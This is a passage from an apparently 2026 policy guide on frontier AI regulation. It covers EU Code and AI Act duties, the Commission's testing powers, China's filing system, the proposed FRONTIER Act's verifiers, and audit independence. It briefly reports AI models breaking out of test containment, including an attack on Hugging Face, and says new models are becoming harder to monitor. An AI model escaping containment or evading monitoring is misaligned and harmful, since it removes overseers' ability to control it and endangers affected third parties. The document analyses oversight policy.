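*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 covers roughly the first three but not manipulation.

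The company's framework must divide each risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and state when the company will run quick tests during training and who is responsible for each risk. The company may not go ahead with development, release or use unless the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests.

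This is the trigger design. The company still chooses its own tiers, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As Stelling and colleagues point out, the Code requires signatories to supply frameworks that meet specified risk-management criteria, whereas SB 53 mostly lists topics for them to cover. The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them and checking that the process works. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored were weak on assigning these responsibilities.

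For each model, the company must also write a *model report* that describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the company may release the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for the regulator to accept it. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if it has a good-faith reason and provides an interim version by the release date.

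The hypothetical company's deadlines would be as follows:

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold (Act) | 15 March 2027 |
| Adopt a framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release (Code) | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after adopting it (Code) | 19 April |
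| Give evaluators access | At least 20 business days before release, as a recommendation (Code) | 3 September |
| Submit the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report (Code) | 1 October, or 22 October |
| Update the report | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions (Code) | 1 April 2028 |

The company must review its framework at least once a year and explain how and why it made any changes in a changelog. Zhu's study of silent revisions suggests that a changelog will help only if somebody compares it with the text, and under the Code the AI Office is mainly responsible for doing so. The Office sees the full framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 does more for outside readers because it requires developers to publish the framework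 itself.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Kodama and Chen list these as 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

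The deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so they depend on how well the company monitors its models. OpenAI realised that its model was involved only a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, or later if the company had taken longer to look.

### The rule on outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each new model. Kodama and Chen explain that the outsiders should get adequate time, computing power and documentation. Where appropriate and secure, they should also get a version of the model with few safeguards and access to its internal workings.

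Under one of two exceptions, a company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks. The later, stronger version of Mythos Preview should score too high to qualify if the company chose a suitable cyber benchmark. But the company makes the comparison itself, so a poor choice of benchmark could exempt a model that needed outside scrutiny.

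The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It can then proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is reasonable while few organisations can do the work. However, a company that offers unattractive terms or very little time may also find nobody, so the AI Office would have to examine the offer to determine whether it was the reason.

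Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do either. The requirement for outside testing comes from the Code, which allows exceptions, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff's tests are enough. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported, however, that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act.

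### What a company gains by signing

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a developer is presumed to have met its obligations only if it complies with European harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has formally adopted). If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

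Meta has declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under Article 55, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares a company's measures with those in an approved code. It also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

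The Code therefore affects even companies that have rejected it. A non-signatory can use a different method, but it will probably have to explain why that method works at least as well as the Code's. Refusing to sign mainly gives a company room to argue about particular measures, such as the use of outside evaluators, but it also brings closer and less predictable supervision.

Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. EU law instead requires companies to adequately assess and reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore violate Article 55 even if it followed a weak framework, and it might still comply if it departed from its framework for a good reason. This removes much of the advantage of vagueness, but only if the AI Office is able and willing to judge whether a framework is adequate.

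### The Commission's powers

The duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office spent that first year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission says it still prefers to start with these dialogues and may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

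#### Requesting information and testing the model

The mildest formal power is to require documents and information. A developer that refuses, or supplies false information, can be fined.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, but only to check compliance when the information the Office has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Evaluation therefore follows unanswered questions or a warning, whereas the NSA review in the American AI Security Act would cover every model above the bill's threshold before release.

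The EU defines testers' access in detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is in force, lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Testers may be allowed to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can be given every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more. The developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, such as making the model respond so slowly that testers run out of time.

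The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. This keeps the test questions secret but removes one way to notice that a model has escaped from the test. The regulation's articles on evaluations require outside experts to keep information secure and confidential but set no rules for containing the model, which is a serious omission after the incidents of 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen's own list of parties that had lost control of AI agents included independent evaluators as well as developers.

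The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation doesn't treat every contract as disqualifying. A strict reading of these criteria could exclude many of the most experienced testers, because AI companies are the main customers for such work. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

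#### Orders and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can act before opening formal proceedings, and the regulation expressly allows it to keep a model off the market. Urgent action requires a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and an initial (*prima facie*) finding that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

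This second condition matters when a model is dangerous but its developer has complied with the law. Such cases should be rare, because the law requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a developer that releases a very dangerous model with weak safeguards has probably failed to do so. They could still arise if a model develops an ability that nobody had reason to expect. The Commission would then have to rely on its ordinary power to require safeguards, which normally follows an evaluation and takes longer.

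The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the documents that those findings mention, with business secrets removed. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on misleading information.

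### The scientific panel and the AI Office

A regulator with these powers needs people who can judge a framework or run a difficult test. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term.

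The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models, but its most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. An alert gives the Office a specific reason to evaluate a model, even if the developer has answered every question, but does not require it to act. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. The same expert could therefore help issue an alert and then test whether it was justified, so it would be better for the Commission to choose different people for the two tasks.

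The AI Office had more than 140 staff when Virkkunen answered a question from a member of the European Parliament in 2026. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a substantial team for a new regulator but a small one for the work, which includes reading frameworks and model reports, following up incidents and preparing cases that large companies may challenge in court. The Commission's list of the systemic risks it has to cover, quoted in Fortune (2026), ranges from chemical and nuclear incidents to threats to fundamental rights.

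The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, split into separate contracts for risks such as biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The contractors were to help model these risks and build and run tests. Tests prepared in advance would let the Office start an evaluation sooner.

The Office's limited capacity matters because most of what it knows comes from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and two other groups, which some researchers and members of the European Parliament also signed. The signatories point out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They want stricter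 regulation, but their observation is accurate. A developer that underestimates its training compute might never appear on the Commission's list.

### The first enforcement actions

Before August 2026, the Commission could access companies' models only if they agreed. KFGO quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI had offered access, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided which EU body would receive access. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Under its new powers, the Commission no longer needs a developer's consent for access once the legal conditions for an evaluation are met.

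The Commission's first formal step was to send information requests to AI companies. By 26 August, it had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen said the Commission asked the leading companies about security, their use of outside experts and how they monitored models after release. By early November, all of them had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

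The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic led to a separate inquiry. Commission officials said in late July that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, The Financial Express reported. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and had sent formal requests. Those requests covered the same topics as the August requests and may have been part of the same round.

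On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, to which the scientific panel had contributed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the companies had to answer:

- in which cases their models had broken out of containment
- whether any of these affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices

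Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If developers can no longer follow what their models are doing, they may not notice the next escape, which would weaken every duty to report incidents.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had to ask again because the companies' incident reports did not give a full picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is compatible with the officials' statement in July, since a company can promptly report the incidents it knows about and still miss others.

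The Commission's enforcement so far consists of requests for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no infringement, imposed no penalty, and not disclosed whether its requests were simple requests or formal decisions. The Commission had not announced any test of a model under Article 92 by late November. Virkkunen told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow.

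Four months is too early to call this a failure, since a regulator that acts on an incomplete account may lose in court. But the Commission sent its specific questions more than three months after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. By the time the Commission reaches a conclusion about a model, the developer may have replaced it. A decision about the company's practices, such as how it contains models during tests, would stay useful for longer.

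### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before release. Lawyers cited by Euronews and Constantin think these provisions mean the Act does not cover the incidents.

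The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't easily fit that definition, even if the model attacks a real company's servers.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official offered another reading. The Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The policy is sensible, but Article 2(8) contains no such condition, and a court may hesitate to add one.

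Other parts of the Act support the Commission better. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the development of models with systemic risk, and the duty to notify begins while a model is still in development. Neither would make much sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so it does not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold. Both companies also sell other models that the Act covers, and the Commission could ask whether the security failures that let one model escape affect those too.

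Both companies have also signed the Code, which applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Breaking the Code is not in itself illegal, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue that a test lay outside rules it had agreed to follow during testing.

If the lawyers are right, Europe's main law on frontier AI doesn't cover the activity that caused the worst known incidents of 2026. The EU could settle the question by amending Article 2(8) so that the exclusion ends when a tested model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. Ordinary research would remain exempt, and developers would know in advance when the EU law applied to them. The exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act should end at the same point.

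### China's filing system

In China, a company needs the authorities' acceptance before offering a generative AI service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

The provider first tests its own service against a national standard. It then submits the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials test the service with their own questions. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the national office for a final review. Hundreds of services have completed the process.

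The current standard appears to be GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | Bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
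| Questions the service should answer | Bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The 2025 standard keeps the same general approach, but its figures may differ from those in the 2024 document.

The tests mostly concern content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including challenges to the political system, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. The system therefore provides much more evidence about procedure than about catastrophic risk. It shows that a state can require self-assessment, repeat part of the testing and do this for many services before release. The limit on refusals is also useful because it stops a provider from passing by making its service refuse almost everything.

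The pass marks would not suit severe risks. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon. The tests also cover only a service's answers to officials' questions, whereas the most worrying cyber abilities appear when a model uses tools over many steps. To test for those abilities, China would need something closer to AISI's simulated networks and would face the same containment problems.

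## Private verifiers between the state and the firm

The European AI Office and China's internet regulator use their own officials to examine developers, and the AI Office hires contractors for work it can't do itself. A government can also license private organisations to examine developers, require the developers to hire them, and mostly just supervise the examiners. The most detailed American plan of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

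Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. He traces its central idea to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation doesn't make companies answer to the public. Under their scheme, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators that offer ways to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the result.

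### Compliance and adequacy

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how they differ. A compliance auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for that model and, if so, whether OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI would have passed if the framework required them only for models with long-range autonomy and the company had followed its own procedure for judging autonomy. An adequacy assessor would also have asked whether safeguards should depend on an ability that OpenAI admits it cannot definitively measure, so OpenAI could have failed that assessment even if it had followed its framework.

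The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, separates compliance auditing from adequacy assessment. A compliance auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe and explain any material departures, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. An adequacy assessor must judge whether the framework and the developer's governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and must recommend corrections for any weakness.

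A compliance auditor would have had little basis to object when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because once the new version of its safety framework took effect, there was no longer a commitment to check. An adequacy assessor could have called the change a weakness and recommended that Anthropic restore or replace the commitment.

Even where the bill requires only a compliance audit, it gives the government some say over what developers' frameworks contain. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for all frameworks and would have to review them every year. These requirements would fill one of the main gaps in SB 53, though how well they did so would depend on how specific they were.

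### Three tiers of developer

The bill sets three tiers for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. The upper two tiers also depend on money, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
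|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess adequacy |

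King defends the tiers as efficient because checking whether a company followed its framework takes much less work than judging the framework itself. But he also points out a loophole in the adequacy assessment, which applies only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and avoid the assessment because it had not yet sold much.

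The gap is wider than King's example suggests. A company that had spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion would be "large" and would need at least a framework and a compliance audit, but one that had spent the same amount and earned nothing would fall into the lowest tier and need no framework. Its models could still be as dangerous as anyone's, particularly if it used them internally. King would require a developer to meet only one of the two tests, which would solve the problem.

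The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds but not lower them. King objects that better algorithms may let a developer reach the same abilities with less computing power. He suggests allowing changes in both directions and also applying the law to models that score high enough on demanding benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. Like the capability trigger in Trump's executive order, the benchmarks would work only if someone tested the model first.

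### From licence to report

To become an IVO, an organisation would have to give the Under Secretary a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on granting or revoking licences.

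An IVO would have whatever access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records its work reasonably required. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO's report would have to describe any serious limit on access. A compliance auditor would work under tighter conditions. To protect secrets, a developer could make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies.

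The bill requires an IVO to report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks justify it. The steps after each report would be as follows:

- On the first day, the IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
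- Within 30 days of the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If an IVO learned between its six-monthly reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. This would help with updated models. If the later version of Mythos Preview had invalidated an assessment of the earlier one, for example, the IVO could not have waited for its next regular report. The assessment would also cover the developer's internal use of its models.

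The bill says much less about what happens when a developer rejects a recommendation. The developer must describe its response, and the IVO must give an opinion on it, which the developer passes to the Under Secretary. The bill does not require anyone to publish that opinion, and its sections on verification do not require the developer to make the correction. The Under Secretary's regulations could require it, since they must cover the circumstances that call for corrective action. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could use the bill's emergency power. For a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency, a developer might have to do little more than publish the IVO's report, with redactions, unless the regulations required more.

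#### A test of benefits against risks

For adequacy assessments, the bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This gives assessors a standard that can apply to any model, but it may permit a great deal of risk.

Suppose a model would probably bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the risk would be acceptable if the benefits only had to exceed the expected loss. Many people would still reject it, especially if the developer and its customers received most of the benefits while the public bore the loss. The assessor would also have to estimate the 5% probability, which Koessler and colleagues considered extremely hard for frontier AI.

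An IVO would therefore have to make a political judgment as well as a technical one. A better rule would set a limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding, and let assessors weigh benefits against risks only below that limit. Congress or the Under Secretary could set it. That would also fit the theory of regulatory markets, in which the government chooses the result and the private regulator finds a way to achieve it.

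### How soon the assessments could begin

The adequacy assessment requirement would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first suitable IVO received its licence on 1 April 2028, developers that were already very large would have to hire one from 1 April 2029. The first yearly compliance audits would be due earlier, from 1 July 2028, because any competent and independent third party could do them without a licence.

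By early September, the bill had only been introduced and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to consider amendments that month and also hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack.

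Trahan has since started rewriting it. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits and disclosures about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill as introduced will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Broadband Breakfast also reported that Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

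### State audits and a voluntary accord

The rewrite could determine whether Illinois keeps the outside audits that its SB 315 requires from 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, transparency and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets of this clause. A federal law with this clause could displace the Illinois audits around the time they were due to begin and replace them with a check that might be weaker for developers below the top tier. Under Trahan's new outline, state laws that protect the public more than the federal one would survive.

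The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden a wider range of state laws, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King. The best reason for a single federal rule is that several states might otherwise require separate audits of the same company by different methods. But a federal law could let one audit serve several purposes without forbidding states from requiring more.

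California's legislature considered private verifiers earlier, in two bills. One of them, SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers legal protection against some claims for injury or property damage. Developers would therefore have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

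The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier instead. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, because one disaster could cost far more than an IVO was worth. But with such broad immunity, a merely careless IVO has little to fear from the courts, so the government has to supervise it closely.

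In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not have required developers to undergo audits. A register like this would complement the Illinois law, since a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. Both California bills belonged to a legislative session that closed at the end of November 2026, so the legislature would have to start again on any version that had not become law by then.

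On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee could help with the weak governance SaferAI found in company frameworks. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the government could not penalise a company that dismissed a critical auditor or ignored the findings. The accord also does not create a licence for auditors that could be revoked for poor work.

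### How deeply an auditor can look

Two audits of the same question can provide very different amounts of assurance. One auditor might spend two weeks reading documents the company selected, while another has months to search internal records and repeat tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed four assurance levels so that readers could tell such audits apart.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor can check specific claims but relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company's practices as well as its models, so the conclusions depend less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 require deeper and longer access. At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper treats level 1 as a reasonable starting point and level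 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels need methods that auditors do not yet have.

If a developer claims that it tested a model before using it internally, an auditor at level 1 could read the test report and ask staff about it. At level 2, the auditor could compare the report with internal logs and find out whether such testing was normal across the company. At level 4, the auditor would have the much harder task of detecting a model that the company had hidden or logs that somebody had altered.

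The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs enough access for something like level 2, with ongoing monitoring added. This would be a large improvement on most current assessments, but a company could still deceive an IVO that didn't know which records to ask for. Governments should probably require auditors to state the level they reached. Otherwise, a company could advertise a short review of one model as an examination of the whole company.

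#### Evaluators inside the company

Working continuously inside a company could help an auditor learn what to ask for. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. It is unclear whether any of these evaluators have started work.

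Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as the company made them, including decisions about internal models that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. They could notice that a test had been skipped because the team was behind schedule, whereas an evaluator who visited every six months might see only a tidy explanation written afterwards.

Evaluators embedded in a company would also depend heavily on it. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers every day may come to share their view of what is normal, and if the company has only promised access voluntarily, it could limit that access or end the arrangement. The most important terms are therefore whether evaluators can report a concern to the government without the company's permission, whether they can publish their findings, and who can dismiss them. Federal Reserve bank examiners also work closely with the firms they supervise,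 but the Federal Reserve employs them and they have legal powers.

### When the assessed firm chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own IVO and pay for the work. King expects the market to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants to hire one known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer a verifier known to be easy to satisfy. An IVO that found fewer problems would cause fewer delays, and outsiders might take years to notice that it had missed something.

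The market would also be very small, since perhaps half a dozen companies would count as very large developers. If three IVOs shared six clients equally, each would have two, and losing one would cost an IVO half its income. That would give developers a great deal of power over their verifiers even if they never made a threat. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can much more easily afford to lose one over a disagreement.

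An experiment with factory inspections in Gujarat, India, suggests how much payment rules can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a different system that they tested on a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting these factories choose, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

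Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. An inspector can also check a smoke reading by measuring again with the same instrument, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Even so, the result is strong evidence that auditors who depend on a client for work can produce systematically misleading reports, and that a government can reduce the problem.

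The FRONTIER Act contains some of these protections. It prohibits a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. Under these rules, the auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again the next year. For IVOs, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

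These regulations would have to settle how an IVO can meet the requirement to be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", not just of its client, when the developers it assesses would probably supply much of its income. King hopes that former engineers from major AI companies will join IVOs. They would bring badly needed knowledge, but some might still own shares in their old employers or want to return. The regulations could require them to sell those shares and bar them from assessing a recent employer.

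The bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeated measurements is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would work best if a different IVO did the second assessment and neither IVO knew in advance which cases the government would repeat. Congress could go further and have the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a fund that all very large developers paid into. Developers would lose the freedom to choose an IVO that understood their systems, but they could still object to one with a conflict of interest.

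### What happened when Boeing certified for the state

American aviation regulation is a cautionary example of delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to the organisation that did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the nose. In a 2021 report, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change.

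The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the regulator.

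The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, its final report in 2020, that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

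These findings do not show that delegation always fails. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and had contributed to aviation's very good safety record. The committee supported continued delegation, with improvements. Even the critical inquiries did not recommend that government engineers do all the work, which would have required the FAA to hire a great many specialists.

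An IVO would also be more independent than Boeing's authorised employees, because it would be a separate organisation with its own managers and would need to show its independence to obtain a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's six-monthly reports would go straight to the government, so a developer could not remove an unwelcome finding first. Congress made a similar change in aviation in December 2020, when it gave the FAA a role in approving the company employees who act on its behalf, protected their direct communication with the agency, and prohibited interference with their work.

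Direct reporting protects much less when the verifier never learns the important fact. FAA engineers could not question a change to MCAS that they did not know about, and an IVO could miss a change to a model's training or safeguards unless the developer had to disclose it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment after a substantial change to a model, but the developer will usually know about the change first. The bill should require developers to promptly notify their IVO of such changes, including changes to models they use only internally.

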